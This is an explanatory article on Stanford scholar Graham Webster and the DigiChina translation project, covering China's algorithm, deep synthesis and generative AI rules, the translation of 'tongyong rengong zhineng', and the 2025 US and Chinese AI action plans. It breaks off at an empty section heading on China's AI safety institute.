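# Graham Webster on China's AI Policy and US Chip Export Controls

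## Who Graham Webster is and how DigiChina works

Graham Webster is an American specialist in Chinese technology policy. He is a research scholar at Stanford University and the editor-in-chief of DigiChina, a project whose contributors translate Chinese technology laws, regulations and policy plans into English and explain them to readers who do not know the Chinese system. Artificial intelligence has been one of the project's main subjects since it began in 2017. Webster also writes and speaks about relations between the United States and China, including US restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. As an editor he has published dozens of other people, who do not always agree, so a view in DigiChina is his only if he signed the piece.

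Webster came to the subject as a journalist. He studied journalism and international studies at Northwestern University and East Asian studies at Harvard. In Beijing he wrote a blog on technology and society for CNET News, which Lawfare's *Graham Webster* lists among his earlier work. From 2012 to 2017 he worked at Yale Law School, where, according to *Graham Webster*, his biography on the site of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he was responsible for the "Track II" dialogues between the United States and China. In these unofficial meetings, scholars and former officials from the two countries work on problems that divide their governments.

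DigiChina began as an informal arrangement. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, which seems to date from 2020, Webster recalled that people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to those who could not read them. They "roped" him in while he was still at Yale. The group set up at New America, a think tank in Washington, with Webster as coordinating editor. Another cofounder was Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

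New America (2019) announced in June 2019 that it would run DigiChina jointly with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, and Webster brought the project to Stanford that year. The handover was gradual, and all new work began appearing on the Stanford site only in March 2021, as New America (2021) wrote that October. Pages from those years list the program at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The program and Webster are now at CISAC.

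### Who makes the rules in China

Chinese authorities publish texts that differ greatly in legal force, and a reader of a translation needs to know which kind it is. Laws, which the national legislature passes, rank highest. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations to carry out the laws. Ministries and agencies write departmental rules, often titled "measures" or "provisions", which are more detailed and also bind companies. An agency's "opinion" or "notice" is usually not legally enforceable. A plan sets goals that guide officials and direct money, but it doesn't impose rules that a company could break.

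The generative AI measures, China's rules for chatbots and similar public services, show how the layers fit together. Article 1 of the April 2023 draft cites as its basis what Webster calls "the three laws": the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. The draft relied on the penalties in those laws and, where they set none, allowed fines of less than 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,500 at the time.

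The agency behind that draft was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which leads on internet content, data and AI services. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, set up to manage and clean up what people could read online. The three laws later extended its reach to cybersecurity, data and privacy. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces its roots to the Communist Party's propaganda system and describes it as a single office with two nameplates. It acts for the state under one and serves a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, China's leader, under the other. Since 2018 the leadership has listed it among the bodies directly under the party's Central Committee, outside the State Council.

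That position has legal consequences. The State Council requires ordinary agencies to publish annual reports on the information they disclose, but the CAC publishes none. It is unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC, or even whether its rules count as departmental rules, because some Chinese texts mention "CAC provisions" as if they were a separate category. The CAC is still powerful. In July 2021 it opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after the company raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market. About a year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion, withholding the full decision on national security grounds.

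The DiDi case shows a limit to what a translation project can do. In the Stanford interview, Webster disagreed with people in Washington who say that Chinese technology policy is all secret. He granted that the political system is often opaque, but said that anyone who reads Chinese can find a lot of public material on what the government is thinking and planning. That is true of rules and plans but much less true of enforcement, where the CAC may publish a short statement without explaining its reasoning.

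The public material includes draft regulations, which Chinese agencies normally publish so that companies, scholars and members of the public can comment. The comment period is usually 30 days, though the CAC has sometimes allowed less. A draft has no legal force and may change considerably. When the final generative AI measures came out in July 2023, w.media's *China Takes Soft Approach to Generative AI Regulation* (2023) reported that the authorities had loosened some of what they had proposed in April. Foreign readers who treat a draft as settled law will therefore misunderstand China's rules, but if they ignore drafts they will miss the stage at which objections can still influence the outcome.

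### How a DigiChina text is made

DigiChina's translation of the same April draft is an example of how the project works. The CAC released the draft on April 11, 2023, with comments due by May 10, and DigiChina sent its newsletter readers an English version dated April 12. *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) lists its four translators in random order, so none is the lead author. They were Seaton Huang, of the Council on Foreign Relations; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University center on technology and security; Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina; and Creemers.

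Webster edited the result, and DigiChina consulted a separate English version by China Law Translate during the editing. The translators put words they added to help English readers in square brackets, such as "[i.e., APIs]" after "programmable interfaces". The full Chinese text follows the English, with a link to an archived copy of the source. Readers can check any phrase against the original, which is useful because the translation was produced in about a day.

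DigiChina published commentary separately in *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of short signed pieces by ten invited specialists. They included all four translators, two lawyers from the firm Covington & Burling, and researchers from other policy institutes. In the introduction, Webster described the draft and listed the questions he had put to the group, but gave no opinion of his own. The answers varied. Toner expected the demands on training data to hold Chinese developers back, while Haluza saw an opening for business software.

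DigiChina's editing extended to individual terms. Where the two lawyers wrote "personal information processing entities", DigiChina inserted a note that its translation uses "personal information handlers" for the same phrase. The lawyers explained that the Chinese term corresponds roughly to a "controller" in European data law. A "processor" under that law only acts on a controller's instructions, so a European reader who saw only the word "processing" could have thought the duties fell on the wrong company.

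In December 2017 China's industry ministry issued a three-year action plan for AI. Only two translators, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, put it into English, in *Translation*, and Webster was again the editor. Triolo was then an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Kania worked at the Center for a New American Security. The work was largely unpaid in the early years, and Hwang, in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, described the translators as volunteers.

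### The 2017 AI plan

DigiChina first reached a wide audience with its translation of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on July 20, 2017. Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary center of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

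Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania had translated the complete text into English by August 1, twelve days later, as *Full Translation* (2017). John Costello, a fellow at New America, commented on the translation. On the same day, the four translators published a commentary, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), in three separately signed parts, one of them by Webster and Triolo.

In 2018, New America described DigiChina's translation as the first complete English version of the plan. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, reposted it in its *In Their Own Words* series, and *China AI Strategy*, a George Washington University guide from DataGovHub, used it as the English text of the plan. This is decent evidence that specialists in and around the US government worked from DigiChina's wording, but it doesn't show that the translation changed any decision they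 made.

The translators first called the document the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation" to match the project's other writing, and added a dated note at the top recording the change. The Chinese phrase, *xin yidai*, literally means "new generation", while "next" suggests technology that has yet to arrive. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) uses both words, with "New" in the title and "next" in the covering notice just below it. The Air Force institute's page still carries DigiChina's original introduction with the older word.

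### When one word changes the argument

The choice between "next" and "new" mattered less than the translation of a slogan that officials use. Since 2014, Xi and other officials have spoken of making China a *wangluo qiangguo*. *Wangluo* means "network", and *qiangguo* is literally "strong country". DigiChina usually translates thephrase as "cyber superpower", and its *Lexicon*, a guide to such terms, gives the editors' arguments for and against that translation.

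They favor "superpower" because the ambition is large and many uses of the phrase imply that only the United States has reached this status so far. But Chinese has a different word for a superpower, *chaoji daguo*, and officials also apply *qiangguo* to fields such as steel, branding and soccer, where nobody would translate it as "superpower". A 2016 commentary also mentions "Western" countries of this kind in the plural, which suggests that the United States may not be the only one. "Cyber great power" avoids the Cold War associations, but it describes a goal poorly because China could reasonably claim to be one already. The editors rejected literal versions such as "strong cyber country" as too weak. China Media Project's *The CMP Dictionary* uses "strong cyber power".

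An American official who reads "superpower" may see a declared plan to match or displace the United States, while one who reads "strong cyber country" may see a development policy like those of many other governments. Both translations come from the same four Chinese characters, and an official reading only the English could not tell how much of the impression came from the translator. DigiChina addresses this by choosing one translation and publishing the reasons for and against it. Webster has warned of a similar confusion over the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

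### Output, funding and the turn to reports

The project has stayed small, but its network of contributors grew quickly. By June 2018 it had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organizations. By the time of the Stanford interview, around 2020, it had published more than 80 translations and analyses, with contributions from more than 40 people, including professors, students and industry analysts. Its first large grant, $250,000 in June 2018, came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The Ford Foundation later gave money that Webster said would "keep the lights on for two years", and DigiChina still names Ford as its major funder.

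In August 2025 Webster told Justin Hendrix, in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025), that DigiChina had originally done a lot of "just translating the raw policy documents", but that translation had become "a little less important" in recent years. He said the project still produced periodic in-depth reports on particular subjects, such as cross-border data flows.

The newsletter's archive supports his account. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the last headline announcing a translation was for the generative AI draft of April 2023. Later issues carried a forum on a proposed Chinese AI law, a report on how Washington and Beijing restrict data flows, an essay on China's data export rules, a piece on China's new AI safety institute, and eight specialists' readings of a message from Xi to the party leadership about AI. In June 2026, the newest item on DigiChina's home page was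 a brief from December 16, 2025 on China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

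## China's rules on algorithms and generative AI

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular uses rather than a single law. Regulators started with recommendation algorithms, and each new set of rules reuses procedures and penalties from the earlier ones. All of these rules build on three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, puts duties on "network operators", a term broad enough to cover almost any company with a website or an app. The Data Security Law governs how organizations handle all kinds of data. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to tell people what they collect about them, get consent in most cases, and collect no more than they need.

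The legislature wrote none of the three laws with AI mainly in mind, but Webster told Hendrix that they have "downstream effects" on recommendation algorithms and generated media. An agency that wants to penalize a large company heavily must also use one of them, because departmental rules alone can impose only small fines.

### The algorithm provisions

The algorithm provisions took effect on March 1, 2022. They apply to any company that uses algorithms to provide information to users in mainland China, whether the system generates content, personalizes a feed, ranks items, filters search results or dispatches work. They cover video apps, for example, and delivery platforms that assign orders to drivers.

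In DigiChina's translation, some of the duties read like consumer protection. Companies must tell users that they use an algorithm and publish its basic principles (Article 16). They must let users switch recommendations off and delete tags describing their interests (Article 17). Delivery platforms must protect workers' pay and rest (Article 20). Other duties serve the party's control of information. Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in trending-search lists (Article 11), and they must stop the spread of unlawful content and report it (Article 9).

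The provisions also created a registry. A service "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" must file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment, within 10 working days of launch, and must also undergo a security assessment. In practice, these services are mostly the larger social media platforms, according to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025). A company that breaks the filing rule and refuses to correct the violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a big platform. Officials can also order it to suspend updates at the same time, which would hurt it much more.

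For DigiChina, Webster compared the final text with the earlier draft. Three more agencies had joined the CAC in administering the rules. The drafters had added articles on fake news, older users and monopolistic behavior, and removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

That deletion affects an example Webster gave Hendrix. A shop has data showing that he likes photography books, guesses that he'd pay too much for one, and raises the price for him. In China, he said, this is "simply illegal". Article 21 of the algorithm provisions bars companies from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices based on consumers' tendencies or trading habits. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban for automated decisions generally. The shop may still tag him as a photography enthusiast and show him more photography books. He can delete the tag under Article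 17 or complain under Article 22.

Webster's summary is a little stronger than the law. Both articles forbid only "unreasonable" differences, so a shop could defend a discount for new customers, for example. Article 32 sets no fine for breaking Article 21, so officials have to look for a penalty in other laws. The Personal Information Protection Law allows heavy penalties, but Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, wrote in August 2023 that as far as he knew, nobody had enforced its provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals. He was commenting on a proposed AI law in DigiChina's *Forum*.

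### The deep synthesis provisions

The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' neutral term for the technology behind deepfakes, and it covers generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The provisions bind the services that offer the tools, the companies that supply the technology, and users. Services must review content and have a way of "debunking rumours", as Zou and Zhang describe it. They also use the algorithm registry.

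The main new requirement was labeling. Services must put an unobtrusive technical mark on what they generate (Article 16) and add a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public (Article 17). Nobody may remove or hide these marks (Article 18). The provisions don't define what would mislead the public, so a cautious company has reason to label nearly everything.

ChatGPT came out within days of the provisions' publication in November 2022. The provisions already covered text, but their drafters had been thinking of fake audio and video, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in DigiChina's forum on the next set of rules. The CAC had released a draft of those rules by April 2023.

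### The generative AI measures, from draft to final

The CAC and six other agencies issued the interim generative AI measures in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. The table compares the April draft, translated by Huang and colleagues, with the July text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, uses a translation by China Law Translate. Small differences in phrasing may come from the translators, but the differences in the table are substantive.

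| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Article 2: services to the public only, with an exemption for companies and research bodies that offer none |
| Accuracy of output | Article 4(4): content "shall be true and accurate" | Article 4(5): providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
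| Training data | Article 7: providers must be able to "ensure" accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7: providers take effective measures to improve the same qualities |
| Security assessment and filing | Article 6: all services to the public | Article 17: only services able to shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| Prohibited output | Article 15: filter it and retrain the model within three months | Article 14: stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
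| Fines where other laws set none | Article 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: none, but officials can order a service to suspend |

The July wording lets companies meet the requirements on accuracy and training data by showing that they took reasonable steps, whereas the April wording required guarantees. No developer can guarantee that billions of scraped web pages are accurate, so every chatbot company would have been in breach of the April wording from its first day. The requirements on personal information changed less, and providers still need people's consent or another legal basis to train on it. Providers also remain responsible as producers of whatever their systems generate, even when another company accesses the model through a programming interface.

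Suppose the bookshop now sells through a chatbot. Article 11 of the draft would have barred it from profiling customers based on what they typed. The July version replaces that ban with one on collecting unnecessary personal information. The shop might therefore be able to note the customer's taste for photography from the conversation, if it followed the privacy law. Article 21 of the algorithm provisions would still bar it from using that taste to raise the price.

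DigiChina published its forum on April 19, 2023, eight days after the draft, so the contributors were predicting the effects of a text that regulators later rewrote. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, warned that the accuracy rule would burden companies if it survived unrevised, because language models learn patterns and cannot tell truth from falsehood. The regulators did not keep the rule as drafted. Helen Toner noticed that Article 2 of the draft covered research while nearly everything after it concerned providers, and she wondered whether a later version would resolve the contradiction, which the July exemption did. She also doubted that developers could practically be held liable for everything business customers did with their models, but the regulators kept that provision.

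Toner feared that the training-data rules would hold Chinese developers back, but by August 2025 Webster was telling Hendrix that Chinese models were "not so far behind". This doesn't quite refute Toner, who was writing about a stricter text than the one China adopted, but the adopted rules have not had the effect she feared.

Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, of the law firm Covington & Burling, asked whether "the public" included business customers and whether the rules reached foreign providers. The final measures do reach foreign providers, since Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. The question about business customers is only partly settled. The exemption plainly covers a company's internal tools, but it is less clear whether it covers software sold to other companies. Such software may also fall under the older algorithm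 and deep synthesis provisions, which apply whether the customer is a business or an individual, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*.

Paul Triolo expected that blocking keywords would fail to censor chatbots and that the CAC would push companies to build political limits into their models. Webster's description two years later partly matches this. He said that the DeepSeek and Doubao apps avoid politically sensitive parts of Chinese history, but that it was an open question how far the censorship extends into the models themselves. The American company Perplexity had been offering a version of DeepSeek's model intended to be free of this censorship.

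Rogier Creemers expected Chinese AI services to develop inside cars and household goods, doing narrower tasks and attracting fewer headlines than their Western rivals. DeepSeek, however, received wide press coverage in January 2025.

Sheehan's forecast has held up best. He described China's method as "vertical", with one regulation for each application, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which covers most uses at once. Regulators must therefore keep writing new rules as the technology changes, but he argued that tools such as the algorithm registry can be reused. Article 17 of the final measures refers providers to the registry, and Article 12 refers them to the deep synthesis provisions for labels. Regulators have kept building on both.

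### Labels, standards and a revised Cybersecurity Law

In September 2024 the CAC published a draft regulation on labelling AI-generated content and a draft mandatory technical standard. Zou and Zhang explain that the drafts called for an explicit label that people can see and an implicit one that software can read, for instance in a file's metadata. Platforms would have to check uploads and add missing labels. The final rules took effect on September 1, 2025.

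Officials were already enforcing labels by then. Every year the authorities run an internet clean-up campaign called Qinglang, or "Clean and Bright", and Webster told Hendrix that the 2025 campaign was checking whether influencers labelled AI-generated content. He described the label as a plain visible notice. Platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had to keep the notice attached as a post circulated and look for signs of AI in posts without one. This makes companies responsible for much of the policing, and they already use machine learning to find banned speech.

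Technical standards specify what the measures leave vague. Regulators softened Article 7 in July 2023, but detailed expectations about training data soon returned in the standards. In February 2024 a national standards committee issued basic security requirements that cover training data, Zou and Zhang report. Under a further standard from 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, developers should vet the sources of their training data, get separate consent for sensitive personal data and test the model with a bank of security questions, according to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*. The number of such standards is growing. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards as of August, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

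The legislature also amended the first of the three laws, the Cybersecurity Law, in October 2025, and the new version took effect on January 1, 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists higher fines, a wider reach over conduct abroad and a new Article 20 on AI. The Lusheng Law Firm puts the maximum fine at 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the algorithm provisions. Article 20 is milder and commits the state to support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms. Jiang's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) also mentions ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight.

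### The AI law that has not arrived

In 2023 the State Council announced it would work toward a general AI law. That August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published its own draft as a reference for lawmakers, though the draft had no official force. DigiChina published an English translation led by Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety, and invited five specialists to comment.

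The scholars proposed a "negative list" of AI activities. A company would need a government permit before developing or offering anything on the list, and would only have to register everything else. A new National AI Office would supervise the system. Makers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many purposes, would have extra duties. An independent body made up mostly of outsiders would have to publish a yearly report on each maker. Articles 25 and 50 called for human control over AI, including systems that act autonomously.

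Two commentators in DigiChina, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi, objected that the scholars hadn't said what would go on the list, though the proposal depended on it. Shi also doubted that a new office would end the rivalry among agencies. The Personal Information Protection Law had put the CAC in charge of coordinating privacy enforcement, but several agencies still shared the work. Shi thought the office would succeed only if lawmakers took powers away from existing regulators. Qiheng Chen liked how the draft divided responsibility between those who build models and those who sell products based on them, but objected that it didn't treat open-source models more leniently, since their makers may lack the money for continuing compliance.

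Webster, who wrote the introduction, took no side on the proposal, but he cautioned in DigiChina that scholars' drafts sometimes come to nothing. A team drafted a personal information law in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of that text is visible in the 2021 law.

More than three years later there is still no AI law. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the head of the national legislature promised only to step up research on AI-related legislation. The State Council went further in its annual legislative plan, which China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) dates to May 11. In National Law Review's translation, it said comprehensive AI legislation "will be accelerated". On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main planning agency, again promised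 to speed it up. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the country still had no unified AI statute.

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng, of the academy that produced the 2023 draft, and Dai Xin, of Peking University, defended writing rules for particular sectors first and a national law once conditions are ready. They also wanted to eventually move algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law to give these requirements more authority.

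### How well the system works

In August 2025, just after attending an AI conference in Shanghai, Webster told Hendrix that China had a "robust and kind of coherent" set of AI rules, already in operation, that the major companies were used to. He contrasted this with the United States, which has no central data privacy law. He said the rules aim to protect the integrity of the information space as the Chinese state understands it. That includes public safety and civil interests that people elsewhere would recognize as legitimate, as well as political censorship, which he said he disagreed with.

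Both aims appear in Article 4 of the generative AI measures. It requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. It also requires them to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion. Companies must comply with all of these rules, so it makes little sense to classify the measures as only safety regulation or only censorship.

Zou and Zhang find the system less coherent. They describe a risk of overlapping rules and note that policymakers never officially explained how the deep synthesis provisions relate to the generative AI measures. Many duties in the measures are too general to apply without further guidance. Model developers and the companies that build apps on their models have the same obligations, though they control different things. The measures also give users no way to appeal if a service wrongly accuses them of generating illegal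 content and closes their account.

Zou and Zhang's most serious criticism is that the measures let officials punish a provider but have no provisions for an injured person who wants to sue for compensation. China's Civil Code might fill the gap, but they found no rules on how to calculate damages from AI or who has to prove what caused the harm. This is compatible with Webster's view, since a system can be clear enough for regulators and large companies to work with while offering little to individual users.

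Webster also said that the rules barely dealt with future frontier systems, meaning models much more capable than today's. He said regulators were "a lot more hands off" on these systems and had issued nothing that seriously addressed the possibility of an AI escaping human control. He was more cautious about making the same claim for biological misuse, because China has a separate biosecurity law.

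The binding rules that have taken effect since then haven't changed this much. The labelling rules concern content. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law provides for risk monitoring but sets no test that a powerful model must pass before release. The 2025 standard, which came out a few months before he spoke, requires security testing but mainly covers training data and the safety of a chatbot's answers. Voluntary guidance has gone further. The second version of a national AI safety framework, from September 2025, discusses both loss of human control and help with making weapons. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He presumably thought the existing rules were not enough.

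## How Webster reads China's aims for AI

China's rules barely address much more capable future systems, which fits Webster's view of what most Chinese officials and companies want from AI. He argues that policy discussion in China centers on applying AI to industry, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, comes up much less often than in the United States. He said this in the August 2025 interview with Hendrix, drawing on a nine-day trip to China that included the World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

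The conference filled two buildings. One held a trade show with humanoid robots, new Huawei equipment and a booth on how the national weather service would use AI. The other hosted panels on finance, green technology and supply chains, as well as policy and AI safety. Webster said that you hear more about manufacturing or running a power system at Chinese events labeled "AI", and more about large models and catastrophic risks at American ones. People in the Chinese industry knew that Washington had designed its chip policy to hold them back, and they could see that their own models were close behind. This created a sense of rivalry, but he didn't think it was "the centerpiece".

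A trade fair exists to sell products, and an American one would probably also have more robots than talk of superintelligence. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on China's open-weight models, offers firmer evidence of the same priority. The brief, which lists Webster third of five authors, cites a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems, only weeks after the company became famous.

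### The Chinese term for AGI

Some official Chinese documents contain *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, and people can cite them as evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence. Webster translates the term as "general purpose artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "general" in the sense of "all-purpose", as opposed to specialized, and it modifies the whole phrase *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"). In the English term, "general" describes the intelligence itself, and AGI usually means a system that matches humans across most mental tasks. Webster calls the strongest version of this idea the "Everything Machine" or the "God Machine", and says the Chinese term doesn't convey the threshold that this idea implies.

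Translating *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "AGI", the standard equivalent, can lead readers to attribute to Chinese officials a goal they may never have had. Suppose a provincial government promises to support *tongyong rengong zhineng*. An analyst in Washington who reads the translation, and thinks of AGI as the machine that will change everything, reports that the province has joined a race to build it. The officials may only have wanted a language model, of a kind that already exists, that local hospitals and factories could adapt to their own work.

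Webster doesn't claim the weaker meaning is always right. He told Hendrix that views in China were "quite diverse" and that foreigners should ask people what they mean. He finds English usage confused too. When Meta announced that it would pursue superintelligence, he thought of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about a machine that could destroy humanity, but he found that Mark Zuckerberg's statement described something closer to "Microsoft Word on steroids".

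William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science policy at Georgetown University, reject the argument about the term. They told Mercy Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang conclude that both sides are "talking the same endgame".

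They have better evidence on usage than anyone could collect at a conference. But people in China also use the English abbreviation "AGI" loosely. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and treats "AGI" there as a business buzzword. The two terms may well be interchangeable, but that would not show what a particular official hopes to build.

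One sentence in the five-year plan that China published in March 2026 encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and ends by calling on the country to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, took this to mean AGI in the strong sense. Its author was puzzled that planners had given humanity's most important invention less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and guessed that they didn't understand it. The weaker translation explains the brevity more simply. A commenter replied that the wording still matters because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan. That is a fair point about how much effort will follow, but it doesn't show whether the effort will go toward AGI in the strong sense.

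### Chinese interest in AGI

Webster grants that some Chinese developers want the Everything Machine. He told Hendrix it was "pretty well documented" that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, is trying to build one.

Others have since spoken more openly. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, talked about artificial superintelligence at a conference. Wu rarely speaks in public, so ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* considered this a possible sign of a changing mood. Even so, he soon returned to industry, giving the example of a superintelligence that designs better cars. In June 2026 one contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* wrote that all the Chinese labs had started pursuing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the key to AI that improves itself.

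Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further and argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI and spreading AI through the economy as a single state-directed project. This conflicts with Webster less than it seems to, because his claim is mainly about what people in China talk about most, and a government can pay for factory robots and AGI research at the same time. The main disagreement is over how much AGI matters to the overall strategy. How Beijing divides its money and chips would be better evidence on that than more ambiguous phrases.

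ChinaFile lists Webster among the contributors to the June 2026 discussion. In the entry that is most likely his, judging by its arguments, the author calls AGI and superintelligence "contentious and often vague ideas" and considers any national lead in reaching them speculative. The author also complains that "artificial intelligence" can mean facial recognition, drug discovery, code generation or chatbots, and says that different Chinese and American companies are strong in different areas.

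### Two action plans in one week

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Three days later China's foreign ministry released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented at the opening of the Shanghai conference. Webster thought the timing was probably a coincidence, but he wondered whether Beijing had heard that an American "action plan" was coming, since Chinese diplomats have several other names for such proposals.

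Webster found the sharpest contrast in how the two governments framed their plans. The American cover has "Winning the race" above the title, and the text repeatedly mentions global dominance and keeping adversaries' technology out of the country. The Chinese plan presents AI governance as a joint effort through the United Nations, with particular attention to developing countries. Webster gave Hendrix two explanations for China's preference for the UN. The generous one is that every country is a member, and the harder-nosed one is that China has a veto in the Security Council. He also saw something new in the plan's proposal for "multi-stakeholder" governance, which includes companies and other groups, because Beijing has traditionally wanted governments alone to run the internet.

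The two plans also have much in common. Both governments encourage open models, support industrial upgrading and seek partners abroad, though Washington looks to like-minded allies while Beijing appeals mostly to the developing world. Webster couldn't work out how Beijing would reconcile openness with its usual demand that technology be "secure and controllable".

Neither government took on firm obligations to limit the most dangerous uses of AI. The Chinese plan committed Beijing to nothing specific, and no other government had signed it when it came out, so Webster called much of it "vibes-based". He thought the American plan paid too little attention to the downsides of AI, from catastrophic risks to discrimination, many of which the Biden administration had identified. This worried him because, while China could discipline its own companies and other states could restrict what American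 ones did on their territory, he couldn't see who would have the leverage to regulate American companies at home. Several people in China had told him they expected any dangers to appear first in American models because those were further ahead.

Both governments have acted since then. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, wrote in a DigiChina forum that the organization was a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, but that she would need to see a broader range of countries join before she believed in it. The Trump administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model posed too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. An executive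 order then set up voluntary government checks in the 30 days before a model's release, according to another ChinaFile contributor.

In that discussion, Webster probably wrote the entry stressing how little either government had changed its habits. China extended its controls on online information to generative AI, and the United States left most problems to the market, lawsuits and existing agencies. According to the entry, other countries can learn from China which regulatory tools work, even if their goals are different.

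### Open models and Beijing's changes of course

China's offer to share AI with the world carries some weight because developers abroad already use Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for models from American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models published there were based on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that downloads are a poor measure of use, since anyone can run an open model privately.

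They give the Chinese state a substantial but mostly indirect role in this success. Beijing educated the engineers, supported the building of computing centers, and has promoted open source since the 2017 AI plan. A recent policy document encourages universities to count open-source contributions alongside publications when judging researchers. DeepSeek itself seems to have had little or no direct state support. Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model had attracted wide attention in the field. This counts against the idea of a single state-directed project, at least for the company that did most to make Chinese AI famous.

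The Chinese government's support for open AI models may not last. In July 2024, Webster wrote about Beijing's changes of course in *China's Tech Turnaround*, an essay for The Wire China. The essay opens with the crackdown that began in 2020, in which regulators blocked the stock market listing of Jack Ma's company Ant Group and all but destroyed the online tutoring industry. Webster treats the crackdown and the heavy investment in AI that followed as parts of a long pattern of shifts in how the government handles technology. On that view, Beijing's current enthusiasm for open models is weak evidence of what it will want in five years. Meinhardt and colleagues similarly warn that a serious AI accident or a national security threat could lead the government to restrict open models quickly.

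### China's AI safety institute

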